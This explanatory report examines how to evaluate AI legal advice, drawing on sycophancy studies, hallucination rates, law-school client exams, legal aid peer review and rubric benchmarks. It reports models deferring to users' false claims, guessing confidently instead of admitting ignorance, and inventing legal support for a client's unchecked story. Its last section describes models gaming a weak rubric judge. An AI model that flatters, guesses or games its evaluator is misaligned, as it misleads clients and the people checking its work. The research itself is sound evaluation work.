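The push is the amount by which the user's claim shrinks the gap in log probability between the right answer and the suggested one. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. For example, a model that gives the right answer an 80% probability and the suggested one 10% has a gap of ln 8 ≈ 2.1, while one that gives them 50% and 30% has a gap of about 0.5. A push of 1 leaves the first model's answer unchanged but switches the second's to the suggested one, although the claim influenced both equally. A model that changes its answers less often may therefore be more confident without being more independent.

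Before any training on human preferences, every model already deferred to users' claims, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's. Later training reduced this deference but didn't remove it. The same training also made the models more likely to give way when a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Before that training, they mostly kept their answers, while every later version gave way more often than the model it came from.

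So changing the ratings would probably not remove all sycophancy. Ratings may not explain all of the later change either, because training after the first stage also includes imitating example conversations. The models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the tests allowed only multiple-choice answers. Some deference is reasonable, since a professor's opinion is evidence. It becomes a problem when the model would otherwise have answered correctly and the claim is wrong, as the warehouse worker's would be if she told a chatbot that she had six months.

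### Sycophancy in 2026

Newer models accept simple false claims much less often than older ones. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) cites a comparison of 22 models in which an older model accepted false claims stated with authority on 80% of questions, while advanced models did so on at most 11%.

Other tests give less reassuring results. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) examined models that handle images as well as text. On average, the models adopted a wrong answer 58% of the time when a user simply stated it and 45% of the time when the user appealed to authority. The models' written reasoning also gave way to simple statements, from 31% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash Preview to 79% for GPT-5.4 Mini. These models are smaller and cheaper than their makers' best, but many people use models like them.

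The results also depend on the task. The audit paper describes an AI agent that judged whether potential customers were worth pursuing. When the company's own records contradicted a salesperson with a stake in the decision, the agent nearly always accepted the salesperson's word. A model can reject a false statement about geography and still believe the person instructing it at work.

Too little agreement can also be a problem. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) gave six models questions on which people reasonably disagree, along with the user's own leaning. All six gave answers closer to their own opinions when asked for advice on a decision the user really faced than when the decision was hypothetical and someone else's, though the size of the shift varied a lot. For a client deciding whether to settle, an adviser who quietly replaces their priorities is no better than one who flatters them.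 So a developer can't solve the problem just by training a model to disagree more.

### Guessing in October and November 2026

A model can also please a user by giving a definite answer when it doesn't know the right one. A guess looks better than an admission of ignorance to anyone who can't check it, and the raters in Hosking and colleagues' study marked refusals down more than any other fault.

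Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests how often models give a wrong answer instead of admitting that they don't know, using questions on more than 40 topics. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of these wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly. When the test came out in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

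The rates below come from two of the firm's later reports, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Suppose that two models each answer 60% of a set of legal questions correctly. If the first gives wrong answers to 59% of the rest and the second to only 4%, the first gets about 24% of all the questions wrong and the second fewer than 2%. The second replies "I don't know" to the other 38%. Users might well prefer the first model because it seems to have more to offer. But a worker who gets a wrong date from it has no reason to ring Acas, as they might if it had replied "I don't know".

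A low rate doesn't by itself make a model a good adviser, since a model that refused every question would score 0%. According to Artificial Analysis, the very small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in September 2026, at 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%.

These figures don't show that training on ratings causes guessing. Tests that count only correct answers also encourage it, because a guess is sometimes right and a model gets no credit for admitting it doesn't know. The test behind these figures also measures what models remember, so a chatbot that can search the web may do better. But the large differences between leading models suggest that frequent guessing results from how developers train them and isn't an unavoidable consequence of being capable.

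### How far this applies to legal advice

None of the experiments that changed a model's training tested it on legal advice. Ibrahim and colleagues came closest to professional advice, but their medical questions were exam questions with fixed answers. Cheng and colleagues studied advice on personal conflicts and used Reddit's verdicts as a proxy for the right answer. Wen and colleagues' raters judged reading comprehension answers and computer programs. OpenAI's users presumably asked some legal questions, but the company published nothing about whether the updated model answered them correctly.

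The best direct evidence of sycophancy in legal work comes from *DLawBench* (2026), which tests models in legal consultations over several turns. It uses court records to check whether a model questioned the client's account or merely built legal arguments on it. *DLawBench* found that models could accept the client's framing and then invent legal support for it. The models used real legal knowledge to defend a story they hadn't checked, so the failure wasn't simply ignorance of the law.

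Part of a lawyer's job is to argue the client's side, so taking that side isn't always a fault. It is appropriate in a letter to the employer but harmful when the client is asking whether to bring a claim. The benchmark shows that models can make this mistake during a consultation, but it doesn't show that training on ratings is the cause. The cause could also be the deference that Yao and colleagues found in models with no such training.

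Wen and colleagues' main result probably extends to law, because it depends on raters being unable to check an answer fully, and lay raters often can't fully check legal advice. Clients may find checking even harder than the raters in the reading task did, since those raters had the passage in front of them and a client rarely has the relevant law to hand. But a client can take longer than the three minutes those raters had, so the effect in law could be much larger or smaller.

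The effect of sadness and false beliefs is also a concern, because people with legal problems are often upset and often mistaken about the law. The warehouse worker has just lost her job and may have read that the limit is six months, so her message could easily contain both. But Ibrahim and colleagues measured the effect in models they had specially trained, and the leading models of late 2026 have had far more varied training, including on tasks with checkable answers.

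Shi and colleagues' results also suggest that emotional messages can reduce a model's accuracy for reasons unrelated to pleasing users. When they added emotional sentences to medical reasoning questions, the accuracy of a Llama model with no warmth training fell from 43% to 29%. The model sometimes directed the user to crisis support instead of answering. A legal chatbot that responded this way to the worker's distress might be kind and say nothing false, but still fail to tell her the deadline.

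## How the legal profession divides assessment between clients and lawyers

Law schools and legal aid authorities also have to judge both an adviser's manner and the quality of the advice. In Britain, some of them have lay people and lawyers mark different things.

The most fully reported attempt took place at the Glasgow Graduate School of Law, which trained future Scottish solicitors. Its students had to pass an exam in which they interviewed a client, played by another student, for about 20 minutes. Tutors, who were experienced lawyers teaching part-time, marked videos of the interviews. Paying them to watch more than 200 videos a year was expensive, and the school had never rigorously checked whether their marks measured professional competence.

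Barton, Cunningham and colleagues (2006), in *Valuing What Clients Think*, tested an alternative from medicine. Standardised clients are lay people trained to play a scripted client and then score the interviewer on a set form. Medical schools already used standardised patients, and from 2004 American medical students had to pass an exam using them to be licensed.

### The 2005 pilot

The researchers began in January 2005 with 234 interviews in which students still played the clients. After each interview, the client rated 13 statements about the interviewer, such as "Listened to me", from −4 to +4. A tutor rated the same statements from a video of the interview, and the interviewer tried to predict the client's answers.

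The tutors' ratings had essentially no correlation with the clients' on any of the 13 statements, and the interviewers' predictions were no better than chance. Eight clients said they would not want the same lawyer again, but in seven of those cases the tutor thought the client would.

Clients and tutors seemed to have similar ideas of a good interview, because their answers to the questions clustered in similar ways. But they disagreed about whether a particular interview was good. Vague wording was part of the problem. When four tutors watched the same video in training, their marks for listening ranged from −2 to +3. Some argued that the interviewer seemed to listen at times, but at other times was more interested in giving legal information than in hearing the significant things the client said. Two tutors thought "listened to the client" was too broad to apply consistently to a whole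 20-minute interview.

Students also made poor clients because some misread the facts, volunteered too much information or knew the law. The pilot is therefore weak evidence about whether lawyers can tell how real clients feel.

The researchers also had forms from 61 interviews with real clients at university law clinics. The interviewers' predictions correlated with the clients' answers on 11 of the 13 statements. The two exceptions concerned failings that a lawyer particularly needs to know about: saying things the client doesn't understand and not grasping what matters most to the client.

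Even the 11 successes may not mean much, because a lawyer could do well by predicting that every client was happy. When asked whether they would want the same lawyer again, 46 of the 61 clients gave the highest possible score. A single factor, which Barton and colleagues call rapport and information exchange, explained more than 65% of the variation in the clients' answers. It covered comfort, respect, listening, trust and whether the client wanted the lawyer again. Hill's survey of attorneys' clients had a similar pattern, so a form with 13 questions may measure little more than a client's overall impression.

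### A form for what lay people can judge

After a small trial with trainee solicitors, the researchers stopped using a satisfaction survey and built a new form in three parts, like the American medical exam.

| Part | What it covers | Who can mark it | Points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Eight impressions of the interview | Standardised client | 80 |
| B | Whether the student asked for seven key pieces of information | Standardised client, using a lawyer's checklist | 14 |
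| C | The student's written note of the interview | Lawyer only | 6 |

They also took advice out of the interview, because lay people could judge much of the fact-finding stage but would need a briefing from lawyers to judge the advice. Students had to concentrate on the facts and the client's aims, and could put any advice in the note.

Each impression in Part A has written descriptions of what the scores mean. For listening, a lawyer who interrupts and talks over the client gets 1. One who rarely interrupts but pays more attention to the notes than to the client gets 3. To get 5, the lawyer must let the client lead where appropriate and repeat the story back to check it. These descriptions make the scores depend less on feeling and more on observation, though the last item, whether the client would return to this lawyer, still measures satisfaction.

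Part B separates legal judgment from observation. The lawyers who wrote each scenario decided which facts mattered, and the client only had to report whether the student had asked about them. In the deadline case, a lay person could tick "asked for the date of dismissal" without knowing that three days made the difference between two time limits.

The checklist still needed careful drafting. One published item, "Asked for your full name and address", contains two questions, and another, "Asked for details of estate", is vague. Some clients and tutors answered "maybe" or wrote 0.5 instead of choosing yes or no.

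Nine people, mostly retired and many of them former teachers, trained as clients to use the form. They first scored a video of a weak interview, which the school's staff had given 15 out of 40 on Part A. The clients gave it between 17 and 29. By their last practice interview, their average score was 30, the same as the staff's. Lawyers needed practice as well. When the tutors later marked the same weak video, they gave it between 15 and 22, so some scored it above 20, the mark the staff treated as competent.

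### What changed in 2006

In January 2006, 265 students each interviewed one of the nine standardised clients about wills and estates. A tutor marked each video on the same form the clients used. The clients' marks didn't count this time, so the researchers could compare them with the tutors' marks without affecting anyone's grade.

On the eight impressions, the correlations between clients' and tutors' ratings ranged from 0.15 to 0.37. All were statistically significant, a clear improvement on 2005, but they were still weak. Even at the highest correlation, the tutors' ratings accounted for only about 13% of the variation in the clients' ratings.

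Clients and lawyers agreed least on "I understood what the student lawyer was saying", and the client is probably the better judge of that. A lawyer watching the video already knows the legal terms and may not notice which ones would puzzle a lay person. Low agreement with lawyers therefore does not always mean that a client's rating is wrong.

Agreement on the checklist was much stronger. Measured by phi, the ordinary correlation applied to yes-or-no answers, it ranged from 0.42 to 0.71. If both markers answer "yes" half the time, they agree in (1 + φ)/2 of cases, so these values would mean agreement on about 71% to 85% of interviews.

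Barton and colleagues also compared the grades that the two sets of marks would have produced: Merit, Competent or Not Yet Competent. On Parts A and B together, client and tutor gave the same grade in 179 of 254 interviews, or 70%. This sounds reassuring, but both gave most students the middle grade, so they would often have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

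It is 0 when two markers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The table shows the result for each part, calculated from the published grades.

| | Same grade | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part A, impressions | 66% | 59% | 0.16 |
| Part B, checklist | 64% | 40% | 0.40 |
| Parts A and B together | 70% | 61% | 0.24 |

Agreement beyond chance between clients and tutors was much higher on the checklist than on the impressions, although the raw percentages of agreement were similar. Failing grades matter most in an exam that decides who may qualify. On Parts A and B, the clients would have failed 38 students and the tutors 28, but only 14 students would have failed under both.

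### When the lawyers were wrong

The tutors' marks were also an imperfect standard. With all three parts included, the tutors failed 18 students. School staff always re-marked fails and overturned eight of the 18.

Four of the eight were borderline, with the tutor and the staff member no more than two points apart on Part A. In the other four, they were four to seven points apart, and the standardised client's score was closer to the staff member's than the tutor's was.

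The school routinely re-marked only the fails, so the number of weak students who passed is unknown. Eight out of 18 also probably exaggerates how often tutors were wrong, because students with the lowest marks are more likely than others to have had a harsh marker.

A single expert's mark can be far from everyone else's. In one interview, the client gave a score of 18 out of 40 on Part A, a fail, and the tutor gave 33, a Merit. The researchers asked seven standardised clients and all the tutors to mark the video without telling them why. Six of the seven clients failed it, and their average was 18.1. The other tutors gave it a narrow pass, averaging 22.5. The original tutor gave it 31 and called it "One of the best interviews I've seen." But the researchers had picked this case because it was extreme, and four other videos on which client and tutor had disagreed showed no clear pattern.

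The clients could be lenient too. Staff and tutors agreed that ten students should fail, and the clients' forms survive for eight of them. On impressions alone, the clients failed only two of these eight, although they gave none of the other six more than 23 out of 40. On the checklist, their scores were very close to the staff's. Some of the ten may have failed because of what they didn't ask or what they wrote in the note, and a client's impressions wouldn't reflect either.

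Barton and colleagues concluded that standardised clients were as valid and reliable as tutors for this exam. The evidence supports a slightly weaker conclusion: neither group was very consistent on impressions, and replacing one with the other probably did little harm. The school switched to standardised clients from the 2006–07 academic year. A lawyer still marked the note, and staff re-marked every fail.

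### What the weights reward

A student's total at Glasgow was 2A + 2B + C, where A is out of 40, B out of 7 and C out of 6. Students needed 80 for a Merit and 50 to pass.

A student could get a Merit from full marks for the client's impressions alone (2 × 40 = 80), even after asking none of the seven key questions and writing a worthless note. A student with a perfect checklist and a perfect note, but the lowest score of 1 on every impression item, would get 14 + 6 + 16 = 36, which is a fail. To pass, this student would need to average almost 2 out of 5 for impressions.

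To get full marks for questioning (a 5), a student is supposed to identify all the relevant facts. The checklist exists because a lay client may not know which facts are relevant.

Barton and colleagues chose these weights because the exam tested communication rather than the application of law. They also roughly kept the balance of the school's earlier marking form. The weights are reasonable for one exam in a course that tests law elsewhere, but the total score would be a poor measure of the quality of legal advice.

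The current national exam for solicitors in England and Wales divides the marking in a similar way but with very different weights. According to the Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Assessments in SQE2*, candidates interview a client for 25 minutes and then have another 25 to write a note with their legal analysis. An actor who is not legally qualified plays the client and marks the interview on skills such as listening, explaining and building trust. The Authority's *SQE2 FAQs* state that these actors don't assess the accuracy of any advice. A solicitor marks the note on both skills and law.

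The score for this exercise is

½ × (interview skills + note skills)/2 + ½ × law

so the actor's mark is worth a quarter of the score. A perfect interview followed by a worthless note would earn 25%, compared with 94% at Glasgow if the student had also completed the checklist. The Solicitors Regulation Authority gives skills and law equal weight so that the quality of the advice counts for enough.

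Even this formula lets candidates make up for getting the law wrong with marks elsewhere. Under the Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Ethics and Professional Conduct changes for SQE2 after 1 September 2026*, the law mark has up to three equal parts: applying the law correctly, applying it comprehensively and, where the exercise tests it, dealing with ethical issues. A candidate with no marks for correctness and full marks for everything else would get 75% if the exercise had no ethical issue and 83% if it had one. A solicitor marking the exercise who spotted a wrong deadline would presumably take marks off elsewhere too, but the candidate doesn't have to reach a minimum in law, because the exam has a single pass mark for the average of 16 exercises.

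The exam's scores are fairly consistent. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *SQE Quality Assurance Report 2024-25* gives a Cronbach's alpha above 0.8 for every sitting in that period. A high alpha means candidates who do well on some exercises tend to do well on others. It doesn't show whether the actors and solicitors are marking the right things, or whether a lawyer would have given the same mark as the actor.

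### Twelve files at a time

The main check on practising lawyers' legal aid work in England and Wales is file peer review, the method that supplied the expert marks in the contracting study. The Legal Aid Agency's *Independent Peer Review Process Document* (2026) describes the current version. The agency and its predecessor have used it for more than 6,600 reviews since 2005, and peer review of this kind has spread to over 15 countries.

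Software randomly picks 15 of a provider's recently closed files in one area of law, and the provider can't choose or swap them. An experienced practitioner in that area reads the first 12 on the list and keeps the other three as spares. The agency doesn't say why it ordered the review. It may have received a complaint, seen an earlier bad result or had no particular reason. Reviewers normally don't assess firms in their own region. The review takes up to 14 hours including the report, or about 70 minutes a file.

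The reviewer gives each file, and then the provider, one of five grades:

- Excellence (1)
- Competence Plus (2)
- Threshold Competence (3), the minimum that the contract requires
- Below Competence (4)
- Failure in Performance (5)

The numbers run the opposite way from those in the contracting study, where 5 was the best.

Reviewers look at the information the lawyer gathered, the advice and what the lawyer did next. On the Legal Aid Agency's *Peer Review Housing Criteria* (2026), for instance, they score how well the adviser recorded the client's instructions and identified the issues. On the *Crime Peer Review Criteria Sheet 2026*, they must also say whether anything the lawyer did or failed to do prejudiced the client.

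The standards change, as the law does. The Legal Aid Agency's *Updated peer review quality guides and criteria sheets* (2026) explains that a reviewer may have to complete two sets of criteria, so that older work is marked under the standard that applied when the lawyer did it.

Unlike the two exams, peer review has no formula for the overall grade. Good work on some of the 12 files doesn't necessarily make up for poor work on others, because every client should get competent service. This protects clients better than averaging the files would, but it makes the grade depend more on the reviewer's judgment.

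The agency cites research by government statisticians which found that reviewing 12 files gives at least 97.5% confidence in a provider's overall rating. But 12 files can still miss serious problems. If one in ten of a firm's files contains a serious error, the chance that all 12 are free of serious errors is 0.9¹², or about 28%. If the rate is one in 20, the chance is 54%. The method is better for deciding on a firm's contract than for finding the clients who got bad advice.

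### Checks on the reviewers

Since a firm can lose its contract because of one person's judgment, the agency has several checks. An independent expert trains the reviewers and compares each reviewer's range of grades with the rest of the panel's. Senior reviewers or the expert check a fifth of the reports that give Threshold Competence and all reports that give a lower grade. If a report's comments don't support its grade, the expert investigates and can ask for a separate review.

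Providers can challenge only the two grades below Threshold Competence, and they have 28 days to do so. The original reviewer considers the challenge and takes any points they reject to a senior reviewer to discuss, and the two decide whether to change the grade. Someone else then checks that they followed the process, without seeing the files.

If the low grade stands, the provider is in breach of contract and must pay for the review. A different reviewer usually examines new files about six months later, again without knowing the reason for the review. A second low grade can end the contract.

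In early figures from Sherr and Paterson's *Professional Competence, Peer Review and Quality Assurance*, providers had challenged 86 grades by December 2006, and reviewers had raised 15 of them (17%) and lowered none. That rate is much lower than Glasgow's eight out of 18, but the two aren't directly comparable. At Glasgow a new marker looked at every fail, whereas under the agency's current rules the original reviewer helps to decide a challenge and may be reluctant to admit a mistake.

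### How often reviewers agree

Scotland has a similar scheme, in which two reviewers independently marked some of the same civil files. Sherr and Paterson report that the reviewers gave the same overall score about two-thirds of the time and agreed more than 85% of the time on whether the file should pass.

As with the grades at Glasgow, the second figure must be corrected for chance. The Scottish reviewers failed an average of 9.7% of files. Two people who failed that share at random would agree on 82% of files, because both would pass most of them. If the double-marked files were typical, a second reviewer would have confirmed only about 23% of the first reviewer's fails at exactly 85% agreement, and about 48% at 90%. One reviewer's fail is therefore weak evidence that the work on a file was bad.

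Reviewers in the scheme read up to five files for each lawyer in a firm, though, and two new reviewers carry out a longer review of any firm that seems to be failing. In the first cycle, 5% of firms went on to this longer review and about 2% to a final one.

An earlier Scottish trial shows why experts disagree. Two trained reviewers marked public defenders' criminal files, and one failed considerably more files than the other because they used different pass marks and treated gaps in the file differently. If a file didn't mention some point, one reviewer always recorded that the point couldn't be assessed. The other accepted the work if nothing suggested that the lawyer had missed the point and nothing in the case depended on it. Once the reviewers had agreed on both the pass mark and the treatment of gaps, their marks became much more uniform.

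Practice and feedback helped the civil reviewers as well. After six months, only eight of 17 had a fail rate within four percentage points of the group's average. By the end of the three-year cycle, 14 of 16 did. The reviewers had become more consistent with one another, as Glasgow's standardised clients did in training, but not necessarily more accurate, because they could all have been making the same mistake.

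### What a file cannot show

Sherr and Paterson explain that reviewers mostly read files because files are cheaper and easier to get, and the other methods are harder to organise. Courts postpone hearings, so an observer may have nothing to watch. An observer in a client interview is intrusive, and the client has to consent. Model clients can judge only some aspects of the service, and it may be unethical to send them to lawyers who haven't agreed to the visits.

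Peer reviewers can assess only what somebody wrote down. The Legal Aid Agency's *LAA List of Audit and Assurance Activities 2025* (2025) describes peer review as assessing the quality of advice "evidenced on file", and the Law Society of Scotland's *C3*, its guidance on peer review, also limits reviewers to the evidence in the file. A lawyer who gives excellent advice by phone and makes no note of it will lose marks. A written record helps the client remember the advice and lets a colleague take over the case, but relying on it means that the grade partly measures record-keeping.

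Reviewers using the Legal Aid Agency's *Peer Review Immigration & Asylum Criteria Sheet* (2026) rate how well the lawyer dealt with barriers to communication and conveyed the advice. Letters are good evidence of this because the reviewer can read exactly what the client read. Notes of meetings are weaker evidence, because a lawyer could write "Advised on time limits, client understood" whether the client had understood or had nodded because she wanted to leave.

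The lawyer who wrote that note may not have known either. At the university clinics, interviewers couldn't reliably predict whether they had said things their clients didn't understand. Glasgow's tutors often disagreed with the standardised clients about this even after watching the whole interview. A file reviewer has much less information than a video provides, and the agency's process doesn't include asking the client.

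An adviser's bad manner can also make a file look better than it should, because the client may withhold facts. If the warehouse worker never told the curt adviser that she was pregnant, the file would contain the right deadline for unfair dismissal and no sign of a discrimination claim. A good reviewer might notice that the adviser hadn't asked what happened in the weeks before the dismissal, but couldn't tell whether the worker had nothing to add or had decided not to confide.

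## Evaluation designs that combine user ratings with checks of correctness

Evaluators of AI advice can combine the judgments of users and experts in at least four ways. They can ask users and experts different questions, have experts write rubrics, collect users' ratings after showing them the consequences of the advice, or have experts check a sample of the answers that users rated.

### Different questions for users and experts

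In the simplest design, users and lawyers each rate only what they can judge. A warehouse worker with an employment problem, for example, would say whether the answer was clear and whether she felt heard. An employment lawyer would mark the same answer for legal correctness and for how well it fitted the worker's problem, and neither would give an overall score.

Users can misjudge even clarity, because an answer can seem clear and still be misunderstood. A better test is to ask the worker what she will do next, and by when. If the answer gave a December deadline and she replies "ring Acas in February", it wasn't clear enough, however much she liked it. If it gave a March deadline, the same reply shows that she understood the answer, although the deadline was wrong. A program could easily compare the date in her reply with the deadline in the answer.

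The closest existing example in law is *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark on which Scale Labs measured how often experts agree. It puts every criterion for a legal answer into one of eight categories. Three of these cover the law itself: legal accuracy, application of the law to the facts, and procedural correctness, which includes deadlines. Others, such as practical utility (whether the answer gives concrete next steps), are closer to what a user could judge. Models tended to do better on practical utility and on following instructions than on correctness, a difference that a single score would have hidden. But professionals wrote the criteria in all eight categories, so PRBench measures what lawyers think a client needs and includes no ratings from clients.

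Raters who are asked separate questions may not answer them independently. Hill's clients gave their attorneys similar marks on everything, and the law professors preferred longer answers. One remedy would be to rewrite each answer as a plain list of its legal claims before the lawyers mark it. That would remove the warmth, but it could also change the advice.

The main constraint on these designs is lawyers' time. At ten minutes an answer, marking 1,000 answers would take a lawyer about 167 hours. That is practical for an occasional test but not for the millions of answers a model produces in training.

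### A weighted sum or a minimum standard

Two scores are enough for diagnosing a problem, but training and ranking usually need one number. The obvious way to get it is a weighted average. Suppose a warm, wrong answer scores 9 out of 10 for manner and 2 for correctness, and a plain, correct one scores 5 and 9. If manner has weight w and correctness has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

- warm and wrong: 9w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 7w
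- plain and correct: 5w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 4w

The wrong answer scores higher when 2 + 7w > 9 − 4w, that is, when w, the weight on manner, is above 7/11 (about 64%). With equal weights, the correct answer scores 7.0 and the wrong one 5.5. With a weight of 80% on manner, the share that Glasgow's scoring form gave to clients' impressions, the wrong answer scores 7.6 and the correct one 5.8.

The alternative is a gate, a minimum correctness score that an answer must reach before its manner counts. A minimum of 6 excludes the wrong answer whatever the weight on manner. This suits the worker's position better, because kindness does not make up for a missed deadline.

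One practical weakness of gates is that they are sensitive to marking errors near the minimum. If lawyers' marks vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points, an answer that deserves a 2 passes about 2% of the time, but one that deserves a 7 fails about 31% of the time.

The other weakness appears in training, where a common method has the model write several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer fails the gate and gets zero, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that question. With 16 answers and a 5% chance that each one passes, this happens 44% of the time.

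A softer gate avoids most of this problem. Answers below the minimum for correctness keep their correctness score but get no credit for manner, while answers above it earn extra for manner. If two answers fall below the minimum, one that scores 5 for correctness still beats one that scores 2, so the model can learn from the difference, but a pleasing manner can't raise either above an answer that meets the minimum.

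### Expert rubrics as tests

A rubric lets experts do their work once, in advance. For PRBench, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. Each criterion has a weight from −10 to +10, with negative weights for faults. A language model, o4-mini, then decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is:

score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

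An employment lawyer might write this rubric for the deadline question, with invented weights: the correct last day (+10), the need to notify Acas (+8), a warning that an appeal doesn't extend the deadline (+7), a plain explanation of tribunals (+3), acknowledgement of the worker's distress (+2), and a date later than the true one (−10). The positive weights total 30.

| Answer | Without the negative criterion | With it |
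|---|---|---|
| Kind adviser (March, sympathetic, explains tribunals) | 17% | −17% |
| Curt adviser (December, appeal doesn't extend it) | 57% | 57% |
| Thorough adviser (March, but everything else right) | 67% | 33% |

The kind adviser scores below the curt one on the rubric with or without the negative criterion. The thorough adviser is more dangerous because, without that criterion, an answer with the wrong deadline covers enough of the other points to get the top score.

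PRBench's quality checks were fairly thorough. Other experts reviewed the criteria and agreed that 93.9% were justified. At that rate, a typical legal task with 17 criteria would have about one disputed criterion. Akyürek and colleagues also compared the verdicts of o4-mini, the model used as judge, with those of two experts on 101 tasks. The average kappa was 0.60 between model and expert and 0.59 between the experts. Judging takes little legal knowledge, because each criterion is supposed to contain everything needed to apply it.

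When PRBench came out in November 2025, the best score on the full set of legal tasks was 50%. On Scale Labs' current leaderboard it is 61%, for Muse Spark 1.3. But GPT-6.2 Astra scores 43%, lower than the much older GPT-5 Pro at 50%. The overall score doesn't show whether the newer model is really worse at these questions or writes answers that cover fewer of the listed points.

PRBench took much of its method from HealthBench, a medical benchmark that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to create. HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and more than 48,000 criteria. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), the leading models' average scores doubled within a year, but their worst-case scores were about a third lower than their averages. A patient or client gets one answer, which may be worse than average, so a benchmark should report both scores.

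Later medical benchmarks have changed the scoring. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions and adjusts scores for length, so a model gains less by writing more. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, has 30 criteria for each case and gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten. This minimum tests coverage rather than correctness, since an answer could meet 20 criteria, miss the most important one and still get credit.

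### When every criterion must pass

Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, passes an AI agent on a task in its Legal Agent Benchmark only if the agent's work meets every criterion. The agent gets a client's documents and a short instruction, and must produce work such as a memo for a deal team. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, argue that a report which finds eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because a missed risk could change the price of the deal or surface after it closes.

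The gate lowers scores sharply. In Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), which covers a separate version of the test from July, Claude Fable 5 met 93.6% of the criteria but passed only 14.2% of the tasks, and 13 of the 28 models passed none. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) has newer results, from 19 November. The table compares them with PRBench's weighted scores for the same models.

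| Model | PRBench legal score | Harvey criteria met | Harvey tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.4% | 96.3% | 27.1% |
| Muse Ember | 55.6% | 95.5% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 57.7% | 95.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 53.5% | 94.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 43.1% | 94.6% | 16.3% |

These models are within two points of each other on criteria met but almost 11 points apart on tasks passed. With only 120 tasks, the standard error on a pass rate of 27% is about four points, so the order of the top few models could easily change. PRBench ranks the models differently, but its tasks are also different, so the scoring method isn't the only possible reason.

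All-pass grading also magnifies grading mistakes. The public version of Harvey's benchmark averages about 60 criteria per task. If the judge wrongly fails 1% of them, flawless work passes only 55% of the time (0.99⁶⁰). Vals AI reports that Harvey removed 17 criteria that no submission could have met. If each was in a different task, 14% of the tasks were impossible to pass before the removal.

Requiring an answer to meet every criterion makes sense for a deal memo, which another lawyer will rely on, but it is too strict for most lay people's questions. The worker benefits from the right date even if the answer omits an explanation of what a tribunal does. A more sensible pass/fail test would include only the criteria whose failure would harm her, and a weighted score could cover the rest. PRBench's existing weights would allow this, because they assign +8 to +10 to the criteria an answer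 must meet to address the question adequately.

### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric can also supply the reward in training. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on medicine and science questions. For most of their experiments, a language model wrote the rubrics, usually with access to a reference answer. Having the judge read the rubric and give one overall mark from 1 to 10 worked better than adding up the rubric's weights with a formula.

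One experiment used 3,500 HealthBench questions for training and 1,000 others for testing. The table shows how the score depended on what was available to the judge during training.

| What the training judge had | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model-written rubric, made with a reference answer | 35.9% |
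| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone raised the score by about 8 points, and the two together raised it by 12. Human-written rubrics did no better than model-written ones, as long as the model had a reference answer. For legal advice, this suggests that a lawyer's time might be better spent writing correct answers than writing criteria. But training with a rubric based on a wrong or outdated answer would lead the model to repeat the mistake.

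Rubrics limited to essential points did slightly worse than full ones (34.9% compared with 37.2%). Removing the criteria about pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the language model wrote pitfall criteria too vague to be useful because it is bad at anticipating which mistakes matter.

GPT-4o-mini, a small model, was the judge in both training and testing. The trained model could therefore have learned partly to satisfy GPT-4o-mini, and this would have looked like improvement in the test. Some of the gain was probably real, because the method also raised scores on a multiple-choice science test by up to 7% relative to training without rubrics.

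### How a model can beat its rubric

Gunjal and other researchers at the same company later tested this worry directly in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). They trained models with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three leading models then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge were rejected by all three panel members.

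With the weak judge, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow. On HealthBench, which wasn't used in training, the model trained with the weak judge peaked early and then lost a quarter of its gain.

Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria, but its mistakes mostly favoured the answer, and training reinforces answers that trigger such mistakes. A judge that agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other could still be a poor source of reward if its errors tend to be in the same direction.

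The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They credited answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, implied a point without stating it, or were only roughly on topic. In the deadline case, a judge might give an answer credit for the warning about internal appeals when it only mentions the appeal. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, split among the three groups in much the same proportions.

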